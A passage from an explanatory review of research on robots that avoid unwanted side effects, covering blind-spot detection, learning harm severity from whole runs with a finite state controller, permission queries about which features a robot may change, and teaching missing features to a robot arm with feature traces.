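| Always asks for help | 13 (100%) | 13 (100%) |

With corrections from a lenient judge, the agent closed about 58 percent of the gap between never asking and always asking, while asking at only 14 percent of steps. This saved a useful amount of human effort, but the agent still made many serious mistakes.

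More accurate labels made one agent worse. In the third row, the judge decided whether each action that differed from the demonstration was acceptable. This removed false alarms, but with the lenient judge the agent did worse than if it had never asked. The demonstrator flew low from the start near copper pipes, but the judge accepted the agent's different actions in those early states, so the agent stopped asking for help there. It then flew high, into states that no demonstration had covered. Without the review, false alarms had made the agent ask for help early enough to stay out of danger.

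Corrections also leave dangerous states unlabeled when the supervisor steers the agent away early. Ramakrishnan and colleagues reduced this problem by having the agent estimate which states its action would have led to and copy the "unacceptable" label to them. This may mislabel some safe states, but in Flappy Bird it brought the reward closer to that of an agent that always asks. In Catcher, adding a limited number of corrections to 250 labels from demonstrations also helped.

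They also tried a demonstrator whose actions were acceptable but not always the best. With this more varied data, the algorithm's accuracy in separating safe states from blind spots rose from 48 to 93 percent. Yet the reward in Catcher fell from 45 to −10, because the algorithm underestimated how common blind spots were and the agent asked for help too rarely. The threshold for asking for help therefore mattered as much as the quality of the labels. Those figures come from 50,000 labels, which would take a person almost 139 hours to provide at ten seconds each.

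No real people took part in these tests. Ramakrishnan and colleagues expect human corrections to arrive late because of slow reflexes, so the agent might attach a correction to the wrong action.

### Features that the agent perceives but ignores

Sometimes the agent can perceive the relevant feature but learned in the simulator that it made no difference. In *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019) use demonstrations to identify such features. The agent trains a model to predict the person's actions from everything it can perceive. It keeps the features that help with this prediction, except those that add nothing to the features it already uses. It then marks a state as a possible blind spot if one of these new features is present and the person and the agent choose different actions there.

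The method also looks for the person's blind spots. In the driving test, the simulated person was familiar with ambulances but not large trucks, and the agent was familiar with trucks but not ambulances. At each step, control went to whichever was less likely to have a blind spot. The pair did much better than either alone, and almost as well as with the best possible rule for handing over control.

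Selecting the features was essential. The trees were green in the simulator but red in the demonstrations and on the "real" road, a difference that didn't matter for driving. An agent that used every feature treated the red trees as a sign of danger and always handed control to the person. Any method that looks for unfamiliar situations runs this risk, because most differences between a simulator and the world are harmless.

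### Effects that depend on history

The missing information may also be something that happened earlier. Suppose a robot carries four boxes across a room, one at a time, and has to cross one of two carpets on each trip. The route over the left carpet takes 4 steps and the route over the right takes 5. Each carpet wears through on the third crossing.

An owner who labels single crossings will approve of the first two and object to the third, although the robot does the same thing in the same place each time. If a third of the labelled crossings cause damage, and the penalty for damage is 10, the robot learns a penalty of about 3.3 for every crossing of either carpet. Every plan then has the same predicted total penalty, 13.3, so the robot takes the shorter route four times and wears out the left carpet. Using each carpet twice would take 18 steps instead of 16 and cause no damage.

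A designer could add the number of crossings to the state description, but a larger description may make the original task too hard to plan, as Srivastava (2023) points out in the master's thesis *Mitigating Negative Side Effects*. The designer would also have to know in advance what to count. Srivastava and colleagues instead ask for one severity label per complete run and let the agent learn what it needs to remember.

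The agent's memory is the finite state controller mentioned earlier. Four internal states would be enough for one carpet in the example: no crossings, one, two, and worn through. The robot's position and surroundings remain in the original model, and the controller stores only the part of the history that affects severity.

A designer first supplies a function that turns each step of a run into a set $\sigma$ of true-or-false values. In the driving simulation, these values record whether there is a puddle with pedestrians nearby, whether there is a puddle without pedestrians nearby, whether the car is driving fast, and whether it has reached its goal. After each step, the controller moves from its internal state $m$ to another state $n$ with probability $\delta(n\mid m,\sigma)$. At the end of the run, it outputs a category $c$ (none, mild or severe) with probability $\omega(c\mid m,\sigma)$.

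The agent has to learn both sets of probabilities from training data that contain only the facts and the final label, with no record of the controller's internal state at each step. Srivastava and colleagues therefore use expectation maximization, which also underlies the Dawid–Skene algorithm. The program starts with a guess at the probabilities and calculates the expected number of times the controller made each move, given the facts and the label of every run. It then updates the probabilities to match these expected counts:
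$$\delta_{\text{new}}(n\mid m,\sigma)=\frac{\text{expected moves from } m \text{ to } n \text{ on } \sigma}{\text{expected moves from } m \text{ on } \sigma}.$$
The program updates $\omega$ in the same way and repeats the calculation until the probabilities stop improving. For the carpet, an internal state that separates runs with two crossings from runs with three would make the labels much more likely, so learning tends towards it.

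The controller needs enough internal states to reach the accuracies given earlier. With one fewer state, accuracy falls to 86 percent in box-pushing and 74 percent in driving, and with only four it is 67 percent in both. Controllers with more states take longer to train, so the researchers chose the smallest one with an accuracy of around 90 percent.

Part of the remaining error in driving is unavoidable. A driving run counts as mild if the car drives fast through puddles, with no pedestrians nearby, for more than a quarter of its route. A finite number of internal states cannot track this fraction exactly on arbitrarily long routes, because the required count can grow without limit.

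### Planning with a memory

The planner combines the controller's internal state $u$ with the ordinary state $s$. If the original model gives probability $T(s,a,s')$ of reaching $s'$ after action $a$, the probability for the pair is
$$P(u',s'\mid u,s,a)=T(s,a,s')\,\delta(u'\mid u,\sigma),$$
where $\sigma$ is the set of facts for that step. The robot can now act differently in the same place, taking the left carpet when it has made no crossings and the right one after two.

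Srivastava and colleagues find the plan with a linear program, a standard way of maximizing a total subject to limits. Its unknowns, $y(u,s,a)$, are how often the agent expects to take action $a$ in each combined state, with later steps counting less. These numbers must respect the slack and the user's limits on each category of harm, and must be consistent with the probabilities of moving between states. The solution gives the probability of each action in each combined state.

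The user has to set those limits carefully because discounting makes harm at the end of a run count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 10 percent limit on severe harm permits it at the end of about 16 percent of 50-step runs. A limit of zero avoids the problem, since discounting does not change zero.

With both limits at zero, the planner prevented all mild and severe harm in box-pushing when the slack was 20 or 25 percent, and in driving when it was 15, 20 or 25 percent. An agent that ignored side effects caused severe harm in 95 percent of box-pushing runs and in every driving run. The older planner, which assigns penalties to single actions, caused severe harm in about 95 percent of box-pushing runs and 99 percent of driving runs, even with a perfect model of those penalties and a slack of 25 percent.

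These comparisons are weaker evidence for the value of memory than they seem. As described earlier, the older planner did just as badly when harm came from single actions. The task also required almost no memory once the limits were zero. In box-pushing, dirtying even a small part of the rug counts as mild harm, so the robot only had to keep an unwrapped box off the rug. In driving, the other agents caused only severe harm, which occurs when the car splashes pedestrians and doesn't depend on how often it has splashed before. A better test would resemble the carpet example, where a robot may cross a limited number of times and has to choose when. The accuracy of the controllers is stronger evidence, because they had to distinguish a rug with a small dirty patch from one that was dirtier.

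The thesis and the paper also describe tests with less strict limits, from 10 to 20 percent for severe harm and 10 to 30 percent for mild harm. With the chosen controllers, the planner again avoided all harm. In box-pushing, where it had found no plan under limits of zero, it did so with a slack of only 15 percent. The earlier failure may have occurred because the controller gave some clean runs a small probability of harm, which a limit of zero would rule out.

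Labelling runs may be easier than labelling single actions, since the person sees the whole outcome. If each run takes a minute to watch, the 75 box-pushing runs would take 75 minutes and the 300 driving runs would take five hours. However, the controller returns to its starting state at the start of each run. If a carpet wears out over a year of separate deliveries, the robot would have to keep its memory between runs to track this, and the owner would have to label periods longer than a single delivery.

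### When the concept is missing altogether

The box-pushing robot that cannot perceive the surface type shows the limits of both methods. After one objection to a push over the rug, every push counts as a blind spot because all pushes look alike to it. The robot could avoid damage by asking for help at every push, but somebody would have to supervise it all the time. If the rug lay beside a sofa that the robot could perceive, the robot could ask for help only near the sofa. Ramakrishnan and colleagues make the same point about a car whose detector picks up 30 percent of ambulances. The car can learn to hand over control when it detects an ambulance, but it will keep driving when it misses one.

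A finite state controller would not help this robot either. If the designer's list of facts leaves out the rug, a run over the rug and a run over bare floor can produce the same sequence of facts but receive different severity labels. The labels then conflict for whole runs, as they did for single actions.

An agent's behaviour can sometimes reveal which feature it is missing. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (2021) describes a program that watches a simulated agent that cannot distinguish red from green. The program infers that the agent does not perceive colour and probably assumes everything is green. The program has to allow for random mistakes. When 30 percent of the agent's actions were random, a version without this allowance inferred additional blind spots that did not exist.

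This works because the observing program can distinguish the colours itself. Similarly, a homeowner who knows about the rug could tell the robot's designer that surface type is missing. The robot would still need a way to calculate surface type from its sensors, and a person can teach it one with feature traces.

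## Asking people which features a robot may change

If a robot can already track whether a carpet is clean, its owner can label that feature once instead of labelling every action that might dirty the carpet. Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed a scheme in which a feature is free if the robot knows that changing it is allowed, locked if the robot knows that changing it is forbidden, and unknown otherwise. Treating unknown features as locked is cautious but can force long detours. Asking about all of them would be "unbearably tedious" for the owner, so the robot has to work out which questions are worth asking.

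This robot starts with more knowledge than a planner that learns from severity labels, because its model lacks only the owner's judgement. It finds the best permitted plan with a linear program, as the planner with a finite state controller does. The program maximises
$$\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a),\qquad x(s,a)=0\ \text{ if a locked or unknown feature has changed in } s ,$$
where $x(s,a)$ is how often the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. The rule forbids even temporary changes, so if a door is a locked feature, the robot may not open it and then close it. It also forbids any plan that might cause a forbidden change, although a designer could instead set a small upper limit on the probability of one.

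### Finding the features that matter

In the example of the robot that has to turn off a switch, the office contains a carpet, three boxes and three doors. Four plans are worth considering, listed here from quickest to slowest:

| Plan | Unknown features it changes |
|---|---|
| Cross the carpet | Carpet |
| Move box 1 out of the way | Box 1, door 2 |
| Move box 2 out of the way | Box 2, door 2 |
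| Walk around the boxes | Door 2 |

Zhang and colleagues call a feature relevant if the best plan would change it under at least one possible set of permissions. The best plan never changes box 3 or door 3, whatever the owner allows, so the robot has no reason to ask about them.

Seven objects give 128 possible sets of permissions, but the robot doesn't have to plan for each of them. It first assumes that it may change everything and finds the route over the carpet, which makes the carpet relevant. It then plans again with the carpet locked. The new plan moves box 1 and opens door 2, so these are relevant too. If the carpet and box 1 are locked, the robot plans to move box 2. If the carpet and both boxes are locked, it plans to walk around the boxes. No plan works if the carpet and door 2 are locked.

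All other combinations repeat one of these results. For instance, locking only box 1 makes no difference because the carpet route doesn't touch it. The robot has solved five planning problems. Zhang and colleagues prove that their procedure never misses a relevant feature, but in the worst case each additional relevant feature doubles the work.

### Choosing a question by its worst-case regret

Suppose the robot already has a safe plan and may interrupt the owner once to look for a better one. In an invented example, plan A is worth 10 and dirties a rug, plan B is worth 7 and opens a door, and plan C is worth 4 and changes neither. The robot may ask about the rug or the door, but not both. If the owner refuses, it must use plan C. The regret of a question is how much more the robot would have gained by asking the other one.

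| What the owner would allow | Value after asking about the rug | Value after asking about the door | Regret of asking about the rug | Regret of asking about the door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the rug | 10 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Only the door | 4 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Both | 10 | 7 | 0 | 3 |

Asking about the rug leaves a worst-case regret of 3, and asking about the door leaves 6, so the robot asks about the rug. By this measure, asking about the door is no better than asking nothing, which also leads to a regret of 6 if the owner would have allowed the rug.

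For larger questions, let $F$ be the set of all features the owner would allow the robot to change, and let $u(Q,F)$ be the value of the robot's best permitted plan after it asks about the features in $Q$. The worst-case regret of $Q$ is
$$\mathrm{MR}(Q)=\max_{Q',\,F}\big[u(Q',F)-u(Q,F)\big],$$
where $Q'$ can be any question about the same number of features as $Q$. The robot asks the minimax-regret query, which is the question with the lowest worst-case regret.

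This criterion needs no estimate of what the owner is likely to say, so it suits a robot that is new to a house. When the robot has an estimate, using the criterion can lead it to ask the less valuable question. If there is a 10 percent chance that the owner would allow a dirty rug and a 90 percent chance that the owner would allow an open door, asking about the rug gives an average value of 4.6 and asking about the door gives 6.7. In this example, asking about the door is better whenever the owner is more than twice as likely to allow an open door as a dirty rug.

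*From Questions to Decisions* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, also measures the value of a question by regret. In one task, an agent plans a blend of syrups using outdated prices. The true price of glucose syrup lowers the profit but leaves the best blend unchanged, so not knowing it causes no regret if the agent knows everything else. The true price of maltose changes the best blend, and not knowing it causes a regret of 0.093. The value of a question can also depend on earlier answers. In the office, asking about a box is useful only if the robot may open door 2.

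Comparing all possible questions takes a long time when each can cover several features. For example, there are 210 ways to choose four of ten relevant features. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm starts with one question and finds the plan that the robot could lose the most value by missing. It adds the features changed by that plan to a list of candidates, then repeats the process with other questions until the plans it finds add no new candidates. It also skips any question that covers no more of the features changed by such a plan than a question it has already examined.

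They tested the algorithm on a 6×6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets, each with its own unknown feature. The robot lost up to 1 unit of reward for crossing a bare square and nothing for crossing a carpet, so it preferred the carpets. The left column and top row were always bare, which guaranteed a safe route. Over 1,500 trials, the algorithm found minimax-regret queries and was much faster than an exhaustive search. A greedy method was faster still but often chose worse queries. Its disadvantage was largest when the robot could ask about four out of ten relevant features. When the robot could ask about nearly all of them, even a random choice worked well.

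An independent test was much less favourable. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) gave the algorithm 30 minutes for each of several small grid problems, with questions about two features and every feature unknown. It solved none of them, because finding all the possible best plans took too long. Their own method asks about individual states, such as whether the robot needs to avoid a certain square. It took less than five minutes even on the largest grids and averaged between about 1 and 14 questions. But it relies on knowing what the person believes about the robot's surroundings. They also chose the person's forbidden states at random, which gives a question about a shared feature little advantage over a question about a single square.

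### When the robot has no safe plan

A robot may start without a plan it knows is safe. For this case, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) has the robot ask about one feature at a time until it either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. The plan must reach the goal, since otherwise the robot could stay safe by standing still. The robot has an estimate of how likely the owner is to allow each change, and it tries to ask as few questions as possible on average.

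One of their examples has three abstract features, which could be a door, a rug and a box. Every route goes through the door and then either over the rug or past the box, which the robot has to move. There is a 50 percent chance that the owner lets the robot change the door, and a 60 percent chance for each of the rug and the box. Asking about the door first takes 1.7 questions on average, because if the owner refuses, the robot knows at once that no safe plan exists. The more obvious approach is to pick the plan most likely to be safe and ask first about its most promising feature, the rug, but this takes 2.24 questions on average.

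To find such questions, the robot keeps a list of the features each plan would change, here {door, rug} and {door, box}. It also keeps a list of barriers, the smallest sets of features that would block every plan if the owner refused them all, here {door} and {rug, box}. When the owner refuses a feature, the robot crosses off every plan that includes it. When the owner permits one, the robot crosses off every barrier that includes it. If all the plans are crossed off, no safe plan exists, and if all the barriers are crossed off, the robot has found one. The simpler of two scoring rules gives a feature $\phi$ with probability $p$ of permission the score
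$$h(\phi)=p\,\frac{\text{barriers containing }\phi}{\text{barriers left}}+(1-p)\,\frac{\text{plans containing }\phi}{\text{plans left}} .$$
With $p=0.5$, the door scores 0.75 and the rug and box 0.5 each, so the robot asks about the door.

The rule can still go wrong. If the owner allows the door with a probability of 90 percent and the rug and box with only 10 percent each, the door still scores highest, so the robot asks about it first and needs 2.71 questions on average. Starting with the rug would take 2.09, because the owner will most likely refuse both the rug and the box. With a more elaborate rule that also accounts for the probability that a safe plan exists, the robot chooses correctly here.

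In simulations with 10 to 14 carpets and 200 random layouts per setting, both rules needed almost as few questions as the best possible strategy. Computing that strategy took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets, while the rules were much faster. On a 10×10 grid with 40 carpets, the robot spent up to five seconds building its lists and then used whatever it had found. The more elaborate rule came closest to an ideal questioner that knew all the answers in advance and asked only the questions needed to confirm them.

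These questions lead to a safe plan but not necessarily a good one. If the owner still has patience, the robot can then ask minimax-regret questions to improve the plan.

### What a yes or no leaves out

A permission question can draw attention to something the owner never thought to mention. An owner who asks a robot to turn off a switch may not realise that the robot might move a box of glassware, but can easily answer when the robot asks about the box. If the robot uses rough approximations to choose its questions faster, it may ask less useful ones, but it still changes only what it has permission to change.

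How many situations one answer covers depends on how the designer defines the features. Saisubramanian and colleagues classify both of Zhang and colleagues' methods as unable to generalise what they learn about side effects across states. This seems too harsh for a single carpet, since one answer covers every route over it. But each carpet in the simulations had its own feature, so permission to dirty one gave the robot no information about the others. A planner that learns penalties by surface type could apply what it learned from a few labels to all forty carpets. Zhang and colleagues suggest linking features that the owner treats alike, so that one answer about a box would apply to all boxes.

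An answer also doesn't show how much the owner minds a change. Suppose that in the rug-and-door example, the owner would give up 5 units of value to keep the rug clean. Plan A is then worth only 5 to them, which is better than plan C but worse than plan B. They should therefore allow the dirty rug if the robot may not open the door, and refuse if it may. The owner knows whether the robot may open the door but not that it has a plan that involves doing so, so they don't have enough information to answer well when asked only about the rug.

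Whether a change is acceptable can also depend on context. An owner may not mind an open door while the robot is working if the robot closes it before finishing. Zhang and colleagues call such a feature revertible and let the robot ask about this separately. If it can ask two questions, a robot using the greedy method asks whether door 2 is locked and whether it is revertible. With the minimax method, it asks about door 2 and the carpet, because closing the door takes only one step and the carpet matters more. But with finer rules of this kind, the robot may have to plan for as many cases as there are states.

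No people took part in any of these experiments, but software agents now routinely ask their users for permission. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that 69.2 percent of survey respondents were less likely to let an agent delete files. Participants also considered whether an action made sense for the task and how easily they could reverse it, and a free-or-locked answer cannot express either consideration. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. When a tool offered suitable limits, participants granted limited permissions, such as sending emails only to addresses at one company, 3.5 times as often.

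*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without approval, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. This evidence supports asking few questions and describing effects in them, as "May I get the carpet dirty?" does. But a careless yes does more damage than a careless label on one action, because it applies to every route over the carpet.

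If the owner refuses a change that every plan requires, the robot in the 2020 paper reports that it cannot do the task safely and stops. Saisubramanian and colleagues object that this is unsuitable where side effects are unavoidable and the agent is supposed to finish its task with as little harm as possible. The objection is convincing when the harm is mild, but stopping is better when the harm is serious. If a carpet covers the whole floor, for example, the owner may prefer a few dirty squares to an unfinished job. The owner can withdraw the refusal, but then the robot is not penalized for dirtying the carpet and has no reason to keep the dirt to a minimum.

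Permission questions also require features that people can understand. Zhang and colleagues assume the robot has such features, but Saisubramanian and colleagues write in their survey that finding suitable representations for these questions is largely an open problem. A robot can easily ask whether it may change a box's position, but a quantity it has learned from camera images may have no name.

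Treating unknown features as locked also protects only the features in the robot's state description. If that description omits the carpet, crossing the carpet changes only the robot's location, which it is free to change. The robot would therefore classify the route as safe and take it without asking.

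## Teaching a missing feature with feature traces

When a robot's state description leaves out something that matters, such as a carpet, someone has to teach the robot the missing feature. One way is to rate many situations from 0 to 1 for how strongly the feature is present. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, argue against this method because the robot would need a very large set of ratings to learn anything useful, and because people are unreliable when they have to put precise numbers on their preferences.

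Bobu and colleagues introduced an alternative, the feature trace, as part of Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL). The 2022 paper extends that method and tests it more widely.

The raw state of the robot in these experiments is a list of 36 numbers. Of these, 27 are coordinates for the positions of its seven joints and two objects around it, and nine give the orientation of its hand. The robot calculates a few features from the raw state, such as the height of its hand above the table, and its reward depends only on those features. The raw state may include the position of a laptop even though no feature measures how close the hand is to it. When a feature is missing in FERL, the robot usually has the data but no formula for turning them into the quantity the person cares about.

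### What a person shows the robot

To teach closeness to a laptop, a person places the robot's hand above the middle of the laptop, then guides the arm away until the distance feels comfortable. The robot records the sequence of states along the way. The person repeats this in several directions and from different heights. With a large industrial robot, the person could use a remote control instead, and with a simulated one, they can drag the arm with a mouse.

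The method assumes that every trace starts at the highest value the feature has anywhere, ends at the lowest, and never shows an increase in between. People meet these conditions only roughly, but the training method tolerates some noise.

The second assumption is too strict for some features. Suppose a robot should keep its hand away from two objects on a table and, less strictly, out of the gap between them. A trace that begins in the gap starts partway down the scale, and the person can specify where with a percentage, such as 60 percent of the full range. Percentages share some of the difficulty of numerical ratings, but a person gives at most two per trace and can usually leave them out.

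### Turning traces into a feature

The feature is a small neural network with two layers of 64 units. It takes the raw state $s$ and returns one number, $\phi(s)$, which should be large over the laptop and small away from it. To train the network, the program compares pairs of states and calculates the probability that the first has the higher value:
$$P(s\succ s')=\frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)}+e^{\phi(s')}} .$$
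This is the same noisy-choice formula, applied to feature values instead of rewards.

Every pair of states from the same trace provides a comparison, because the earlier state should have the higher value. The ordering loss adds up the errors over all such pairs:
$$L_{\text{ord}}=-\sum_{(s,s')}\log P(s\succ s') .$$
If the network puts the earlier state 2 units above the later one, the pair adds 0.13 to the loss. It adds 0.69 if the two values are equal and 2.13 if they are 2 units apart in the wrong order.

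Training on order alone would let the network assign values from 10 down to 8 along one trace and from 3 down to 1 along another. The robot would then treat the end of the first trace as closer to the laptop than the start of the second. To prevent this, the equivalence loss compares the starting states of different traces with each other, and the final states with each other:
$$L_{\text{equiv}}=-\sum_{(s,s')}\big[\log P(s\succ s')+\log P(s'\succ s)\big] .$$
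Each term is smallest, at 1.39, when the two states have the same value. A difference of 2 units in either direction raises it to 2.25. If the person has rated a start at 30 percent, the program adds the missing 70 percent of the range to that state's value before comparing it.

The network minimises $L_{\text{ord}}+\lambda L_{\text{equiv}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the equivalence loss. This weight is necessary because ordered pairs far outnumber equivalence pairs. For example, ten traces of 21 states each give $10\times(21\times20/2)=2{,}100$ ordered pairs but only 90 equivalence pairs, 45 between starting states and 45 between final states. Bobu and colleagues found that, with such an imbalance, training could settle on a network that gave the starting states quite different values from one another, and likewise the final states. They therefore set $\lambda$ to 10 and added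 extra copies of the equivalence pairs to the training data. Finally, they rescaled the output so that the weights of different features are comparable.

A person who moves an arm ten times thus supplies 2,190 comparisons. The robot learns less than this number suggests, because the comparisons come from 210 states on ten lines, and neighbouring states are nearly the same. The comparisons also give only the order of the states along a trace, so the robot can't learn from them whether a hand 10 cm from the laptop is much safer than one directly above it or only slightly safer. The network fills in the size of these differences with some smooth curve, much as a researcher has to choose the ratio between "mild" and "severe".

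### Noticing that a feature is missing

Teaching begins when someone pushes the robot out of its planned path. The robot first checks whether one of its existing features explains the push. FERL takes this test from *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020). The test estimates the reliability parameter $\beta$ of the noisy-choice model from each push, whereas most methods fix it in advance. A low estimate suggests that the person was trying to change something for which the robot has no feature.

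The estimate depends on how efficient the push was. The robot calculates how the push changed its known features and finds the weakest push, $a^*$, that would have changed them by the same amount. It compares this with the actual push $a$:
$$\hat\beta\ \propto\ \frac{1}{\lVert a\rVert^2-\lVert a^*\rVert^2} .$$

Suppose the robot's only feature is the height of its hand above the table. A person pushes the hand sideways, away from a laptop, with a strength of 10, and accidentally presses it down with a strength of 1. A downward push of 1 alone would have changed the height by the same amount. The squared strength is 101 for the actual push and 1 for the downward push alone, a difference of 100, so the robot's confidence is low. If the person instead pushes down with a strength of 10 and sideways with a strength of 1, the squared strengths are 101 and 100. The difference is 1, so the robot's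 confidence is a hundred times higher.

In FERL, the robot stops and asks for traces if $\hat\beta$ is below 0.1, a threshold that the researchers did not tune extensively.

Bobu and colleagues checked the estimate with 12 people, who pushed a physical robot arm to change its distance from the table, its distance from a person or the angle of a cup. They then recalculated $\hat\beta$ for robots with different sets of features. The estimate was close to zero when the robot lacked the relevant feature, and significantly higher when the robot had it. But the higher values varied widely, because some people pushed more accurately than others. An inaccurate push can therefore produce a low estimate and make a feature seem to be missing when the robot already has it.

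Another 12 people corrected the arm while it was learning. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, it behaved more as they wanted if it estimated its confidence than if it trusted every push. When it had the feature, the two versions did about equally well. Participants also noticed fewer unwanted changes to parts of the task that had been right when the robot estimated its confidence. They did not find that this version understood the task better, which is unsurprising, since a robot with low confidence in this study only learned less from the push. When confidence is low, FERL instead asks the person to teach the missing feature.

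The test can fail to detect a missing feature when an existing feature explains the same movement. In an experiment with complete demonstrations, 12 people moved a cup while keeping it away from their own bodies, and the robot had no feature for distance from a person. From one starting position, the robot correctly found that it could not explain their movements. From another, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided a laptop, which the robot did have a feature for. From such a path, it concluded with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. A robot that made this mistake would not ask for a lesson and would keep carrying coffee close to people wherever no laptop was nearby.

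The same experiment also produced false alarms about a feature the robot had, closeness to the table. By the robot's formula, the best path drops straight to the table and then runs just above it, but most people lowered the cup gradually. Single demonstrations therefore fitted the feature poorly, and the robot identified it clearly only after combining all 12. If a robot asks for traces after a false alarm, the person spends time teaching the robot a feature it already has.

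Low confidence can mean that a feature is missing or that the noisy-choice model poorly describes how this person moves, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell which. They also expect missing features to be harder to detect when the robot can represent more preferences, because one of them will more often fit by accident. A robot that has learned many features may therefore be worse at noticing the next missing one, unless it receives more input with greater variety. The FERL experiments measure how well the robot learns features and rewards, but not how often it asks for a lesson at the right time.

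### Learning how much the feature matters

The robot learns from traces what closeness to a laptop is, but not how much it matters. Someone who wanted the robot to film a laptop screen from nearby could give the same traces. The robot therefore adds the new feature with a weight of zero, which leaves its behaviour unchanged, and returns to the push that led to the lesson.

The robot first extends the push into a smooth change of the whole path, then adds up each feature along the planned path, $\tau$, and the changed one, $\tau_H$. If $\Phi$ is this total and the weight $\theta$ is the penalty per unit of the feature, the update is
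$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\alpha\,\big[\Phi(\tau_H)-\Phi(\tau)\big],$$
where $\alpha$ is a step size that the designer chooses. Suppose closeness to the laptop adds up to 6 along the planned path and 2 along the changed one. With $\alpha=0.5$, the weight rises from 0 to 2, and the robot plans a new path that stays further from the laptop.

People tend to change several features when they push a robot, even if they mean to correct only one. The robot therefore updates only the weight of the feature that changed most, which is the new feature when a person has just taught one.

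One push gives a rough idea of how much the feature matters. If the person had pushed more gently and reduced the total only to 5, the weight would have been 0.5 instead of 2. So two people who care equally about their laptops can teach different penalties because one of them pushes harder. If the robot still comes too close, the person can push again, and each correction raises the weight. The penalty therefore depends on someone being there to watch, as with the corrections described earlier for planners.

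FERL can also build a reward from scratch before the robot starts work. The person teaches each feature with its own traces and then gives a few demonstrations of the whole task. The robot adjusts the feature weights until its paths have about the same feature totals as the demonstrations. Unlike one push on one feature, a demonstration shows how the person balances the features against each other. For example, it can show how long a detour they would make to avoid the laptop.

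### Tests on a physical arm

Bobu and colleagues tested the learned features on a JACO arm, a robot arm with seven joints. They chose six features that they could also write down as formulas, which gave them correct answers to compare with:

| Feature | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Table | Height of the hand above the table |
| Coffee | How far the cup is from upright |
| Laptop | Closeness to a laptop, within 30 cm horizontally |
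| Moved laptop | The same, with the laptop in a position that no trace included |
| Person | Closeness to a person, reaching three times as far in front of them as at their side |
| Between objects | Closeness to two objects and, to a lesser extent, to the line between them |

An expert, meaning someone who knew how the algorithm worked, recorded 20 traces for each feature, or 40 for the moved laptop and the pair of objects. The researchers trained networks on random selections of these traces and compared the networks' outputs with the formulas at 10,000 points within the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. They divided each error by that of an untrained network, so a value of 1 means that training did not reduce the error.

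With more traces, errors fell and depended less on which traces the program had selected. Four traces were enough for good results with the table and the laptop, but more complex features needed more. With ten traces, most of the learned features closely resembled the formulas. The exception was the pair of objects, for which the network learned the general shape but not the finer detail.

If a trace takes 20 seconds, ten take a little over three minutes, compared with the 83 minutes estimated earlier for 500 labels on single actions. However, the labels were used to learn a complete penalty function, while the traces are used to learn only one feature, without its weight.

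The small number of traces also depended on how the researchers had prepared the raw state. A complete description of the arm and its surroundings takes 97 numbers, many of them redundant. With so few examples, a network can easily pick up a number that happens to change along the traces but has nothing to do with the feature. For instance, the hand may also turn as the person moves it away from the laptop. The researchers reduced the list to the 36 numbers for positions and hand orientation. Even then, they found it difficult to train on both kinds at once, so in the main tests they gave each network only the positions or only the orientation.

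They also tried to automate this choice by training one network on positions and another on orientation, using half of the traces, and keeping whichever predicted the other half better. This method chose correctly in about 85 percent of the experiments, but the learned feature got worse when it chose wrongly. Removing more irrelevant numbers helped further. With only the nine coordinates of the hand and the two objects, the network learned the finer detail of the feature it had missed before. A household robot with a camera has far more than 97 numbers to choose from, and Bobu and colleagues leave images to later work.

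The expert also had to plan the traces. Ten copies of the same trace teach the robot no more than one, so the traces have to start in different places. For the moved laptop, the expert recorded traces with the laptop in various positions. If the laptop had stayed in one place, the network could not have distinguished closeness to the laptop from closeness to that spot on the table, and the robot would have kept avoiding the spot after someone moved the laptop. The planner that learned penalties for particular locations had the same weakness.

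### Comparison with learning from raw states

A robot could skip features and learn a reward directly from its raw state. Bobu and colleagues compared FERL with a method of this kind, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. This method trains a neural network to give higher rewards to the paths people demonstrate than to the paths the robot would choose under its current reward. The network has to learn from the demonstrations both which features matter and how much.

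In the first comparison, the robot lacked one feature, which concerned the laptop, the table or the person. The true reward gave equal weight to this feature and to one that the robot already had, and no weight to the angle of the cup. The researchers gave the rival method the known features too, and chose its demonstrations carefully. It also had more data. Ten demonstrations averaging 61 states gave it about 610 states, while ten traces averaging 31 states gave FERL about 310, plus the pushes that set the weights.

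FERL's reward was closer to the true one than the rival method's with every amount of data, and it improved steadily with more traces. The rival method did not improve consistently with more demonstrations, and its results varied a lot depending on which demonstrations were used. It learned roughly where the laptop or the person was but failed to balance this against the other feature. When the researchers had both robots plan paths between 100 random pairs of start and goal positions, FERL's paths scored better under the true reward.

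In the second comparison, the robot started with no features, and the true reward depended on one, two or three. FERL received up to ten traces per feature and one demonstration for each feature in the task, while the competing method received up to 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations. For three features, that is roughly 1,120 states for FERL and 1,920 for the competing method. When the table was the only feature, the competing method eventually learned a good reward and planned paths as good as FERL's. FERL did better with two or three features.

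This is partly because a feature trace starts with the cup over the laptop, where someone demonstrating how to carry it around the laptop never holds it. A trace also isolates one of the person's concerns, while a demonstration combines them all in one path.

The test favoured FERL in one respect. The true reward was a weighted sum of features, and the expert taught FERL exactly those features, one at a time. The results show that teaching features separately helps when the teacher knows which features make up the reward, but not how FERL would compare if the teacher chose the wrong features or could not name one.

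### What novices taught

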